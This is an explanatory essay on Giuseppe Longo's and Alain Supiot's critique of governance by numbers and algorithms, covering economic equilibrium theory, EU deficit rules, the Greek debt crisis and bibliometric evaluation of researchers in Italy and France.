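# Giuseppe Longo on governance by algorithms and rule by numbers

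## Supiot's account of law and numbers, and how Longo came to it

Giuseppe Longo is an Italian mathematician and computer scientist, emeritus at the CNRS (the French national research organisation) and the École normale supérieure in Paris. He argues that a society that governs itself by metrics, optimisation and algorithms gives up law and democratic debate, and that neither mathematics nor physics justifies doing so.

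Longo takes his main distinction, between government by law and governance by numbers, from the French jurist Alain Supiot, a specialist in labour law who taught at the Collège de France. Under government by law, an authority adopts general norms after public debate, and judges interpret them case by case. Under governance by numbers, officials and managers steer people and institutions by measurable targets and indicators. Longo extends Supiot's idea to governance by algorithms, meaning rules that a machine can apply without interpretation.

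### Longo's work and the idea of an algorithm

Longo's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a mathematics degree from Pisa in 1971, with a thesis on the computational complexity of recursive functions, the functions that a step-by-step procedure can compute. He taught mathematical logic and then computer science at Pisa, with stays at Oxford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. In 1990 he moved to Paris and founded the journal *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science*, which he edited until 2015. He later turned to biology, co-directing a seminar on theoretical biology from 2007 to 2012 and holding an adjunct post at the Tufts University medical school in Boston from 2013 to 2019. The IEA de Nantes, the research institute where he came to know Supiot's work closely, lists two books from these years, one with Francis Bailly on the "physical singularity of life" (2011) and one with Maël Montévil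 on organisms and biological time (2014).

An algorithm is a finite set of formal instructions that gives the same result whatever machine runs it and whatever notation it uses. For example, Euclid's procedure finds the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last divisor. A schoolchild with a pencil and a computer working in binary both get 6. In the 1930s logicians proposed several exact definitions of what such procedures can compute, among them recursive functions, Alonzo Church's lambda-calculus and Alan Turing's imaginary machine. These definitions look very different but yield the same class of functions. Longo spent the first part of his career in this field.

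The procedure gives the same result whoever runs it, wherever and for whatever purpose, because nothing outside the symbols can affect it. Legal rules do not work like this. Bourdeau (2017), in *un essai original d'analyse juridique*, picks out Supiot's example of accidents at work. Before anyone can count them, somebody has to decide what an accident at work is, and whether a suicide can be one. A program can add up the cases once that person has decided and recorded the answer in the data. Adapting a rule for a machine therefore means settling such questions in advance and removing the context that a judge would have weighed, which is where Longo's objection to governance by algorithms starts.

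### Supiot's argument

Supiot developed the argument in two lecture series at the Collège de France between 2012 and 2014 and published it as *La Gouvernance par les nombres* in 2015. An English translation followed in 2017.

Supiot's argument begins with the claim that law has to stand above the people it binds. In *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, he borrows a comparison from the philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem. A living body regulates itself, and doctors know what health is but have difficulty with disease. In a society, everyone can recognise disorders such as poverty or corruption, but people disagree about the ideal, justice, and no mechanism inside society produces it. Just as quarrelling children appeal to a parent, adults appeal to a judge and a statute, which rest on principles that nobody can prove, such as equal human dignity. Supiot calls such authority heteronomous,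 meaning it comes from outside the parties. In his 2013–14 lectures, as summarised by the Collège de France, he called it the first condition of freedom under law.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a contract. Supiot points out in *État social et mondialisation*, the printed summary of the 2012–13 lectures, that buyers and sellers can calculate and pursue their own interests because a third party, the state, guarantees what they cannot calculate: who they are, what they own and that promises bind. He traces the ideal back to Athens around 500 BC, where the word *thesmos*, for law imposed from outside, gave way to *nomos*, for law that citizens give themselves. In Rome the priests who guarded the law also interpreted it.

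Supiot also traces the hope that calculation could bring harmony. He starts with Pythagoras and moves to medieval merchants, whose double-entry accounts were the first modern institution to give numbers legal truth. He then turns to the mathematicians of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries who tried to compute the credibility of witnesses. By then calculation was used for more than description. In the eighteenth century, people debated whether the state should compel inoculation against smallpox, which would defeat the disease but kill some of those inoculated. Most enlightened thinkers wanted to decide the question from the data. The mathematician D'Alembert objected to settling a human problem by calculating from imperfect data.

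Supiot sees Taylorism and Soviet planning as the twentieth-century forerunners of governance by numbers. Taylorism, the "scientific management" of factory labour, made the worker a cog in a machine, and the welfare state compensated workers for this without abolishing it. The Soviet planning agency, Gosplan, appeared on the official chart of scientific and technical bodies, so economic decisions counted as science and were not open to political dispute. Law became a tool for carrying out the plan. Supiot places Soviet planning only halfway to governance by numbers, because the plan still reached citizens as an order from above.

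The remaining step was for people to internalise the norm, which Supiot links to a change of model from the clock to the computer. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), applied the feedback model to society as a whole. Four years later the management writer Peter Drucker proposed management by objectives, in which employees help to set their own targets, then measure and close the gap between target and performance. Drucker warned against using the targets as a means of domination and did not think that every aim could have a number. In Supiot's account, managers went on to make both mistakes. Bogg (2019), in *Escaping Labor Law's Matrix*, a long review by a professor of labour law at Bristol, quotes the book's central contrast between a subordinated worker, who obeys rules, and a "programmed" worker, who reacts to information from the surroundings.

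Supiot closed the 2012–13 lectures with a case from a savings bank, the Caisse d'épargne Rhône-Alpes Sud. The bank continuously compared its branches with one another, and the employees within each branch. It set no official quota; the only aim was to do better than the others. From any desk, staff could follow live what every salesperson in the bank was doing. On 4 September 2012 a court in Lyon banned the system. The judges observed that nobody could know at the end of the day whether he or she had worked properly, since that depended on everyone else's results. An employee can comply with a rule such as "explain the risks before selling the product", and can argue with a manager or before a judge about whether she did. The benchmark had replaced this kind of standard with a ranking, which gave employees nothing to comply with and let one rise only when another fell.

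Supiot finds the same structure at the level of states. His model case is Article 3 of the European fiscal treaty that came into force on 1 January 2013. It sets the aim of a balanced budget or a surplus, translates this into numerical indicators, and adds a timetable and an evaluation procedure. This leaves a parliament less room to decide, after debate, how much to borrow and why. In *La Gouvernance par les nombres*, a review for the International Labour Organization's journal, Maupain (2017) adds the example of the World Bank's "Doing Business" programme and connects it with the doctrine of "law and economics", under which national labour laws compete like products.

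The last step concerns allegiance, Supiot's term for a tie of personal dependence and loyalty that replaces equal subjection to law. When the law no longer protects people equally, they seek protection from someone stronger and give loyalty in return. Each then behaves according to their place in a network. Bourdeau lists Supiot's examples, which include the chain of subcontractors that came to light when the Rana Plaza garment factory collapsed in Bangladesh, and the compliance programmes that the United States imposed on multinationals that had broken its embargoes. The Collège de France's *Governance by the numbers* (2020), a notice for the paperback, presents it as a paradox that the search for a wholly objective form of power ends in something close to feudalism.

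### Criticism, and the case for numbers

Jacky Fayolle, writing from the French statistical office Insee, discussed Supiot's book twice. In *Vers la fin de l'histoire de la statistique*, Fayolle (2016) asked what statisticians make of the charge, since they produce the figures. In *« La gouvernance par les nombres » est-elle la fin de l'histoire*, Fayolle answered at length and with some sympathy.

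His best point concerns the Soviet Union, whose aftermath he saw first-hand on missions for the European statistical office. Because Soviet statisticians also judged whether enterprises had fulfilled the plan, enterprises and ministries bargained over the figures. The system came to depend on gaps and biases in the statistics, and by the early 1990s the profession was in ruins. On this evidence, the planners subjected statistics to politics, as they had law, rather than governing by numbers. Supiot's claim survives in a narrower form, since Gosplan did draw its legitimacy from calculation, even when the calculations were fictitious. But those fictions make the Soviet Union a weak example of actual government by numbers.

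Fayolle also objects that Supiot moves very quickly from Gosplan to the neoliberal present. In the decades after 1945, Western governments built national accounts and, in France, an indicative economic plan, which helped the welfare state that Supiot defends to grow. Social insurance needs large numbers of contributors to pay for risks that no individual could bear. Supiot himself grants part of this, since he accepts that mortality statistics revealed differences in death rates by wealth and working conditions, and that modern social law took shape around such findings. In the same period, other people used statistics to justify sterilising those they classed as deviant. Because the same technique served both ends, something else has to decide between them, which supports Supiot's view of law but weakens the case for his suspicion of counting.

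Supiot and Fayolle also disagree about secrecy. Supiot argues that courts classify facts in the open, after hearing both sides, while statisticians do so out of public view and without a comparable procedure. Fayolle replies that debate over statistical conventions has grown considerably in recent decades, notably in France's National Council for Statistical Information, and that legal principles can be just as opaque to ordinary citizens. He also rejects Supiot's demand that social science confine itself to what it can count exactly, because this would rule out most modelling and estimation, as well as the debates about method through which researchers correct one another.

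People can also use public statistics to hold power to account, and this is the strongest case for them. Fayolle suspects that Supiot is still attached to a state that owes nobody an explanation, and sees evaluating public policies as one way to civilise it. Bogg discusses a case about employers. A Spanish trade union went to court to make Deutsche Bank record the hours its staff actually worked, and the European Court of Justice endorsed the view that employers must keep such records, because legal limits on working time can't be enforced effectively without them. But Bogg, drawing on Supiot, warns that the same duty might one day be used to justify wristbands that track a worker's every movement. *What Numbers Do*, the foreword to a collection on numbers in government, gives examples outside the workplace. The estimate that ten per cent of Americans are gay shaped the gay rights movement,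 and a place in the census can give a minority a sense of inclusion. Chappe, who writes on equality at work, says Supiot presents law and number as antagonists. She contrasts this with the work of Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics who shared the criticism of present-day practice but did not describe a steady decline.

Supiot allows for much of this at the end of the book. In passages that Fayolle quotes, he writes that idolatry of law can do as much harm as idolatry of numbers. He asks for adversarial debate, of the kind a court requires, over how any number with normative force is made and interpreted. Fayolle accepts this without reservation. The Lyon bank and the Spanish time records no longer conflict on that reading, because a worker can use a record of hours to contest what the employer did but could contest nothing in a ranking. But Fayolle criticises the larger thesis that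 a single drift towards calculation explains the troubles of work, government and Europe together, calling it close to a single-cause explanation.

Bogg, who admires the book, thinks Supiot is too categorical about the "withering" of the state and the "dethronement" of law. Nationalist governments in Hungary and Poland reasserted state power, and so did Britain over Brexit. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down fees that had priced the most vulnerable workers out of employment tribunals. Supiot's own lectures support Bogg's criticism, since he describes law as developing immune defences against governance by numbers and gives the Lyon judgment as an example.

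Bourdeau would have liked a sharper definition of allegiance. Subcontractors and employees have always depended on stronger parties, and without a sharper definition it is hard to say whether such ties have multiplied or only changed form. He also thought the book's appeal to Kurt Gödel added little. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, but further argument is needed to show from this that calculation has limits in law.

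Fayolle says the book hardly touches on big data. Jurists have since taken up that subject. *La critique de la gouvernance par les nombres* (2025), an article in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, examines the legal questions of digital technology in light of Supiot's work. Longo had come to Supiot from computing a decade earlier.

### The discussions in Nantes

Supiot founded the Institut d'études avancées in Nantes, according to a note on him from the Romanian bookseller Libris. The institute brings together resident scholars from different countries and disciplines. Longo was in residence there in 2013–14, while Supiot was giving the second series of lectures in Paris.

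In *Les lois des dieux, des hommes et de la nature*, Longo (2015) recalls proposing two informal meetings to the other residents. Scientists, jurists and historians from France, China, India and Turkey took part, and the starting point was Supiot's book *Homo juridicus* (2005). Supiot already opposed reducing human beings to units of account in that book. He wrote that the ability to calculate is an essential part of reason but not the whole of it, and that the work of thought is to give the calculation a meaning.

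The group discussed how the notion of law varies between periods and cultures, and how it bears on different kinds of knowledge. Longo was struck by the differences. Some Chinese thinkers look for balance and regulation where Europeans look for commands, and among some African peoples law almost always forbids and rarely recommends. In his own field, he had a related quarrel with biologists who had replaced descriptive laws, like those of physics, with a "programme" of instructions written in DNA. Supiot was making much the same complaint about managers and workers. The meetings led to a research project at Nantes on the idea of law. The two men stayed in contact, and Supiot wrote the postface to a book of Longo's in 2023.

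## From laws of nature to rules for society, 2014–2018

Longo directed the Nantes project, *Les lois des dieux, des hommes et de la nature* ("Laws of gods, men and nature"), from 2014 to 2017. Physicists write their laws as equations, and the project's main question was what "law" could mean in biology, where organisms evolve. Longo expected the answer to matter beyond biology, because economists, and later people who quantify social life, had taken mathematical physics as their model. He planned about two colloquia a year, smaller meetings with the institute's residents, and a collective book.

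One colloquium took place in Nantes on 15 and 16 October 2015. Longo edited the proceedings, which Spartacus published in 2017 under the project's title. The fifth chapter is by Olivier Rey, a French mathematician and philosopher, who reached a conclusion close to Longo's in a different way.

### How physics got its laws

In *La confusion des lois*, Rey (2017) starts from the two meanings French dictionaries give for "law". A law can be a general rule that people must follow, or a general regularity that anyone can observe. A thief does not refute the law against theft and, if anything, shows why people need it. But if a planet departed from the law of gravitation, the law would be wrong.

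Rey asks why Europeans use the word "law" for both nature and society. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought the usage was left over from childhood, since children under seven or eight believe that things obey orders. The philosopher Henri Bergson attributed it to popular feeling. Rey rejects both explanations, because the people who began to speak of laws of nature in the late seventeenth century were scientists who were separating the study of nature from morals. His own explanation is theological. In the fifteenth century Byzantine scholars brought Plato's works back to Italy, and Christian readers placed Plato's Ideas in the mind of God. If God made the world from nothing, the only order that could exist before the world was mathematical, so the world had to follow mathematics. Scientists could then call their equations laws, because God had laid down the rules for both planets and people.

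Longo also thinks that religion and jurisprudence gave the scientific term "law" its authority, but he is more cautious about the dates. He cites the historian Sophie Roux, who observed that Galileo never spoke of a "law of falling bodies" and that Boyle and Mariotte never spoke of a "gas law". Scientists used the term consistently only from the eighteenth century. In Longo's view, it became exact when Newton and his successors wrote laws as equations, which required a space in which to write them.

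He traces this space to Italian painting. In his Annunciation of 1344, Ambrogio Lorenzetti used perspective to place an infinite God in a finite room, with lines that converge on a point at infinity. Descartes and Desargues gave space a mathematical form, and Newton's equations describe bodies moving through a space and time that exist before the bodies move.

In the nineteenth century physicists extended the idea to phase space, the space of all possible states of a system. The state of a pendulum, for example, consists of its angle and its speed. Each possible state is a point on a chart with these two axes, and the equation of motion gives the curve that the pendulum follows from any starting point. The possible outcomes are known in advance even when the result is random, as with the six faces of a die. In quantum physics the Schrödinger equation governs probabilities in a very abstract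 space, but physicists still define that space in advance.

Within such a space, physicists can often identify the path a system takes as the one that minimises some quantity. Longo calls these optimal paths geodesics, a term from geometry, where the geodesic between two cities on a globe is the shortest route over the surface.

### Why life does not fit

Longo contrasts all this with Darwin's principle of descent with modification. Physics relies on quantities that stay the same, such as energy, whereas organisms vary a little each time they reproduce. New forms of life also change their surroundings, which makes further forms possible. For instance, bacteria that gave off oxygen changed the air, which allowed animals that breathe oxygen to evolve. A list of life's variables made before that change would not have included lung capacity. Longo therefore holds that small fluctuations can change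 the space of possibilities as well as the path through it. He and the biologist Maël Montévil call this relation "enablement", because earlier forms permit later ones without determining them.

Longo applies the same reasoning to human history, particularly economic history, in work with economists and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. For example, the internet created jobs, goods and crimes that no economist in 1950 could have listed as possible outcomes, so nobody then could have calculated the best path through them.

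This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have computed the best course for a society over several decades. It is much weaker against short-range calculation. Rey accepts that mathematics can handle many processes inside living things, though not life as a whole, and public administration is similar. The possible ways to assign nurses to next week's shifts are known today, so a hospital can reasonably look for the best one. Longo's general argument does not settle how far ahead a given calculation can reach, which is a practical matter.

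In the essay, Rey also objects to government by science on grounds that do not depend on biology. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone do not establish what ought to be. So even if economists had found laws of the market as exact as Newton's, a parliament would still have to decide whether it wanted the result. Rey quotes Victor Hugo as someone who hoped to avoid that decision. In 1875 Hugo looked forward to a day when people would observe laws instead of making them, since nobody puts "two and two make four" to the vote.

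Rey also sees a drawback in Hume's separation. If nothing in the world supports a norm, disputes about norms may become contests of strength. He cites a French senator who told opponents of same-sex marriage in 2013 that the law reflects the balance of power at a given moment, "full stop". Supiot responds by placing unprovable principles above the parties, while Longo puts more weight on public debate.

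### Walras and Poincaré

Longo's argument moves from physics to policy through economics. Léon Walras founded the theory of general equilibrium, in which prices bring supply and demand into balance in all markets at once. In *Les conséquences de la philosophie*, Longo argues that many people still believe an economy reaches its best state if nobody interferes. That belief treats society as a set of individuals who each maximise their own profit, and leaves out their ability to build a common world by talking to one another.

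Longo is right that Walras borrowed from physics, because Walras said so. Walras (1909), in *Économique et Mécanique*, set a buyer's choice beside a steelyard, a balance with arms of unequal length. He used the word *rareté* for the intensity of the last need that a good satisfies. If r stands for this intensity and v for value in exchange, a person who trades goods A and B is best off when

r_b / r_a = v_b / v_a.

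Walras concluded that economics was a mathematical science on the same footing as mechanics and astronomy. He derived a rule for buyers and the law of the steelyard by the same steps. If wine costs twice as much as bread, a buyer should exchange bread for wine until the last glass is worth twice the last loaf to her. A steelyard balances when the forces on it are inversely proportional to the lengths of their arms. Walras also compared market prices with the masses of the planets. The only difference he admitted was that needs are private, while everyone can see a balance.

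The correspondence does not support Longo's next claim, that Henri Poincaré, the foremost French mathematician of the time, had already "demolished" equilibrium theory in a letter to Walras. Longo (2019) again presents the letter as a severe blow in a lecture abstract, *Usages et biais de l'instrument mathématique*. The Henri Poincaré Papers, in *4-83. Léon Walras* (2023), list ten letters between the two men from 1901 to 1909, and the one Walras received on 1 October 1901 is mostly friendly. Walras was pleased enough to ask permission to print it, and he put it at the end of his 1909 article.

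Poincaré tells Walras that he has misunderstood an earlier remark about "just limits", and that his definition of *rareté* seems legitimate. People can say they prefer one satisfaction to another, but it makes no sense to say that one is twice as great as the other. The temperature scale was once arbitrary too, since physicists measured temperature by the expansion of mercury and could have chosen another substance. Mathematicians may use such quantities as long as their conclusions don't depend on the arbitrary scale, and Poincaré says Walras meets this condition. His one criticism, at the end, concerns Walras's assumption that people are infinitely selfish and infinitely clear-sighted, a simplification like ignoring friction in mechanics. Poincaré accepts the selfishness as a first approximation but thinks the clear-sightedness may call for "some reservations".

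Those reservations help Longo, because nobody can foresee possibilities that do not exist yet. Poincaré also says in the letter that he has no way to compare two people's satisfactions, which may help Longo more. A planner who adds up everyone's satisfaction to find the best outcome for society must therefore decide how much each person counts, and cannot settle that by mathematics.

Longo also says that Walras's equations determine a single optimal path. But in the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that an economy that meets the standard assumptions can have many equilibria. Each is optimal only in the sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which can be true even of a grossly unequal society. The theory therefore doesn't justify a minister's claim that a policy is the only one economics allows.

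### Government, governance and the optimal plan

Longo set out the political side of the argument in an interview with Paolo Bartolini, which the Italian university-policy site ROARS published in September 2016. An extended English version, *Complexity, Information and Diversity, in Science and in Democracy* (2018), appeared on the journal Glass Bead's website. A further revision, *Information, science and democracy, for an ethics of scientific knowledge* (2020), appeared in a Springer volume on trust.

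In the interview, Longo takes up Supiot's contrast between government and governance. He adds his own image of the geodesic to describe how managers under governance look for the optimal path and present it as the only possible one. Government, he insists, requires organised dissent. He sees this kind of governance in both Stalinism and neoliberalism, since both treat the state as a large enterprise.

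His chief example of an optimising technique is linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity when all the relations are straight lines. Longo knows such methods at first hand, as his first post at Pisa, from 1971 to 1973, was in optimisation. A small case shows how the technique works. A town council has 4 million euros to divide between clinics (x) and schools (y), and the clinics can use at most 3 million. The limits are

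x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The plans that respect these limits form a four-sided figure. Because the quantity to maximise is linear, its highest value occurs at a corner, so the council only needs to check four plans.

| Clinics, schools (million euros) | 3x + 2y | 2x + 3y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3, 1 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 0, 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

If a million spent on clinics counts for 3 and a million on schools for 2, the best plan is 3 million for clinics and 1 million for schools. If the weights are swapped, the best plan is nothing for clinics and 4 million for schools. If both count equally, these two plans tie, along with every plan on the line between them, such as 2 million for each.

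The example supports Longo's main complaint. The method cannot determine whether the council should value clinics over schools, and an official who announces "the optimum" without giving the weights hides that political choice. But the example also shows, contrary to Longo, that optimisation need not produce a single path. Geodesics in geometry need not be unique either, since infinitely many equally short routes join the North Pole to the South Pole.

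The calculation can also help the council deliberate. With the first set of weights, adding a million to the budget raises the best score from 11 to 13, while letting the clinics use another million raises it only to 12. A councillor who thinks the budget is too tight can cite the two-point gain.

Longo's history of the technique also needs correcting. The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published the first methods of linear programming in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. George Dantzig developed it independently for the US Air Force in 1947. Longo describes Gosplan's engineers as the first to govern this way, but Stalin's planners made little use of Kantorovich's work. Boldyrev and Düppe (2020), in *Programming the USSR*, say the opportunity for such methods came after Stalin's death in 1953.

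The American labour economist John R. Commons used the phrase "human resources" in *Industrial Goodwill* in 1919, twenty years before Kantorovich's pamphlet, so Longo is wrong that the idea began in the Soviet Union. Peter Drucker took it up in 1954. Longo's broader point does not depend on where the idea began. An hour of labour can be entered in a linear programme in the same way as an hour of machine time, and any distinction between them has to come from the people who write the constraints.

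### Deficits, Greece and numerical rules

Longo's first political case is the deficit rule that Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy promoted. He says their agreements would make the punishment of states that break it "automatic" and potentially mechanisable. Supiot took the resulting treaty, the Fiscal Compact of March 2012, as his model case. It limits a country's structural deficit to 0.5 per cent of national income, or 1 per cent if its debt is well below 60 per cent. The structural deficit is what remains after economists remove the effects of booms, slumps and one-off measures.

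The treaty uses the word "automatically" for correction, not punishment. If a government strays significantly from its target, this must set off a correction mechanism in national law, and the government must take measures within a defined period. The country chooses between tax rises and spending cuts, and the mechanism must respect the prerogatives of the national parliament. A government may also deviate temporarily in a severe downturn or after an unusual event outside its control.

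Penalties follow separate procedures. The EU's Court of Justice can fine a state up to 0.1 per cent of national income for failing to write the rule into national law, but only after court proceedings. For excessive deficits, the euro countries promised to back the European Commission's proposals unless a qualified majority of them objected. This made sanctions harder to block, and it is the procedure closest to what Longo describes. Yet in July 2016 EU governments found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits, and in August, shortly before Longo's interview appeared, they set both fines at zero.

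The rule's reliance on expert interpretation is a better reason to worry about it than its supposed automatism. To calculate a structural deficit, economists must estimate what the economy would produce under normal conditions, a figure that nobody can observe and that economists often revise years later. The rule therefore needs a great deal of interpretation. Specialists in the Commission and finance ministries do most of it, and members of parliament have difficulty following their work.

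The EU revised its own budget rules in April 2024, although the treaty remains in place. Each government now negotiates a spending path over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. A country with debt above 90 per cent of national income must still plan to reduce it by an average of one percentage point a year, but governments have more room to argue about their circumstances. In July 2025 they activated an escape clause for fifteen countries that wanted to spend more on defence.

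The second case is Greece. Citing Supiot, Longo says that in July 2015 the creditors made the Greek government confess its mistakes over the debt and publicly renounce its policy and the result of a referendum. He calls this an act of allegiance, in Supiot's sense. In the referendum, held on 5 July, about 61 per cent of voters had rejected the creditors' previous terms. A week later the leaders of the euro countries, including Greece, issued a joint statement on a new loan.

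The statement contains no confession in the form Longo describes and no formal renunciation of the vote. It attributes the worsening debt to the easing of policy over the previous twelve months, which covers the government's time in office and the last months of its predecessor. It also required Greece to re-examine laws that went back on earlier commitments, and to agree draft laws in relevant areas with the creditors before showing them to the public or parliament. Longo exaggerates the ceremony, but he is largely right that Greece depended on its creditors. The Greek parliament approved the first measures that week by a large majority, but the banks were closed and it had few alternatives.

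Greece also had to introduce "quasi-automatic" spending cuts in case it missed its budget targets. The creditors had to approve these cuts first, so people still decided when the rule applied. The case is much better evidence of what creditors can impose on a debtor than of a formula replacing politics.

In both cases, Longo leaves aside the question of whether a legislature that debates and adopts a numerical rule has stopped deliberating. An ordinary speed limit suggests that it has not. Parliament can debate whether 50 kilometres an hour is right for a town, a driver rushing someone to hospital can later plead necessity before a judge, and a later parliament can change the number. By Longo's own criteria, this is government by law, even though the rule contains a number and a camera can enforce it.

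Germany is a harder case because it wrote a limit on borrowing into its constitution in 2009. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. The judges had to interpret what counts as a response to an emergency, a question no formula could settle. In March 2025, after a public argument about defence and infrastructure, parliament amended the limit. Deliberation had continued, but the change required two-thirds of the votes in both chambers rather than a simple majority. The Fiscal Compact is even harder to change, because a parliament that no longer agrees with its limit must either persuade other governments to amend the treaty or leave it.

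## Citation counts and data mining, 2014–2020

The form of rule by numbers that Longo knew best was bibliometrics, which universities and ministries used to judge researchers like him and their work by counts of papers and citations. The computer scientist Luca Aceto says in *Email from Luca Aceto* (2009) that Longo wrote the protest against bibliometrics that the editorial board of *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* published as *Editors’ note* (2009). All 34 board members signed it, including Robin Milner and Dana Scott, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

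The editors asked readers to imagine a citation index for the year 1600. Able geometers were then describing the movements of the planets with epicycles, circles that turn on other circles around the Earth, and citing one another's books. They would have had excellent scores shortly before astronomers abandoned epicycles. The editors feared that young scientists who needed a good score to get a job would not dare try anything new. They also thought the scores unreliable, and quoted an analysis in which one index's top journal ranked 195th in another.

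However, Kepler did not publish his elliptical orbits until 1609. A committee of leading astronomers in 1600 would probably have preferred the same geometers.

### Citations as a majority vote

Longo (2014) argues in *Science, Problem Solving and Bibliometrics* that scientists build theories first and the problems come afterwards. Nobody could work on the problems of a Sun-centred astronomy before someone had decided to look at the planets from the Sun. He says a hard problem within an existing theory also needs a new framework. Managers, who are trained to solve problems that others set, see science as the same kind of work and want a simple way to score it.

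Longo compares citation counts to a poll of every scientist in a discipline. The impact factor, a score for journals, counts only citations made within about two years of publication. But a democracy also needs a minority that is free to work out an alternative, and Longo thinks that new scientific ideas always start in such a minority. Poincaré's geometry of non-linear systems attracted little interest for about 60 years, and Alan Turing's 1952 paper on how patterns form in living things had few followers for 20 years. Researchers who must put their citation scores at the top of their CVs can't wait decades for others to take up their ideas.

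These examples aren't evidence against citation indexes in particular, since Poincaré's colleagues ignored his work without any index to guide them. David Ruelle and Floris Takens needed six or more attempts to publish their 1971 paper on chaos because journal editors and referees turned it down. The comparison with voting is also loose. An author can cite fifty works in one paper, some to refute them, so a small school of researchers can collect a respectable number of citations without winning over the majority.

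Longo's alternative is a committee of three to five people who read the candidate's work. He sees an advantage in having many such committees. Suppose an original candidate has a one in ten chance with each. If the committees judge independently, after ten applications she has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if all ten use the same citation score and the first refuses her, the other nine almost certainly will too.

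Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested part of this claim on 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to journals from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of the papers were novel by this definition. The most novel papers, the top 1 per cent of each field, were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in the first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. After 14 years, their odds of being in the most cited 1 per cent were 40 per cent higher. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage.

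This supports Longo's complaint about the impact factor, because a two-year count undervalues work that later turns out to matter. It doesn't support his stronger claim that bibliometrics "forbids minority thinking", since longer counts favoured the novel papers. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using more indicators and counting citations over longer periods. But they also measured success by citations, so their study can't detect good ideas that nobody took up.

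### Self-citation in Italy

Italy went further than other European countries in using counts to decide academic careers. A 2010 law created a national evaluation agency, ANVUR, and introduced a national qualification that candidates need to become associate or full professors. In the sciences, ANVUR counts a candidate's articles, citations and h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of the candidate's papers have at least h citations each. At first, candidates generally had to beat the median of current professors on two of the three counts before a committee of five would judge their work. ANVUR included self-citations, so someone with ten papers cited nine times each could raise her h-index from 9 to 10 by writing one more paper that cited them all.

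In *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019), Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich looked for the effect in national totals, which also include citations between colleagues who agree to cite one another. For each of the eleven G10 countries, they measured "inwardness", the share of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with an author in that country. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62 per cent for papers from 2000 to 30.73 per cent for papers from 2016, or about 10 percentage points. The average rise for all eleven countries was 5.22 points. Until 2009 Italy's inwardness followed much the same trend as that of Britain, France and Germany. Between 2008 and 2016 Italy had the largest increase of the eleven countries in 23 of 27 fields.

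International collaboration can also raise inwardness, but Baccini and colleagues found no unusual growth in Italy's international collaboration. They could not rule out that Italians had turned to narrower topics, though it is hard to see why researchers in so many fields would have done so at the same time, and only in Italy. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) again identifies Italy as the only G10 country with an anomalous trend.

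D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) disagreed in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*. They examined a list of the world's 100,000 most cited scientists, about 2,000 of them Italian, and found no significant problem. But scientists that successful rarely need extra citations to pass a threshold, and D'Antuono and Ciavarella did notice a small deviation lower down the list.

The best evidence on individuals comes from *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021). Abramo and colleagues followed more than 15,000 Italian professors and allowed for differences such as the number of earlier papers each could cite. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5 per cent on average after the reform, and the rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain. Very few cases were extreme. The researchers warn that a higher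 rate need not mean cheating, because professors who expect their citations to be counted may credit their earlier work more carefully.

D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggest leaving self-citations out of future evaluations. This would remove the easiest way to inflate citation counts, but researchers would still gain something from citing themselves. Abramo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that each self-citation leads to roughly one extra citation from other people after a year, and roughly three after five years.

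Longo had warned of networks of fake reciprocal citations, and the national figures fit that warning. None of these studies tests whether Italian scientists gave up original work, which was his main fear.

### Peer judgement and the reforms of 2026

The Italian government set its thresholds to stop weak candidates from becoming professors, and a national minimum limits what a local committee can do for a favourite. People who read a paper are also influenced by things other than its contents. Jürgen Huber and colleagues, in *Nobel and novice* (2022), sent reviewers the same finance paper under different names. Of the reviewers who saw only a little-known author's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw only the name of the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith.

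Reviewers can be wary of novelty too. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 experts, who gave lower scores to the more novel ones. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18 per cent lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers, and editors and referees decide what journals print. Small committees therefore protect originality only if they differ from one another, which is more likely across many universities than within a small field whose members all know one another.

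The CNRS, Longo's former employer, has moved a long way towards his position. In 2024 it gave up Scopus, one of the two main commercial citation databases. On 1 January 2026 it cut access to the other, Clarivate's Web of Science, which saves it 1.4 million euros a year. Its deputy head for science, Alain Schuhl, accepts that the CNRS will temporarily be unable to compare itself with other institutions, and says that the principles for future comparisons "still need to be reinvented". The CNRS now directs its researchers to OpenAlex, an open database that also counts citations, so the change of supplier matters less than whether committees stop relying on the counts.

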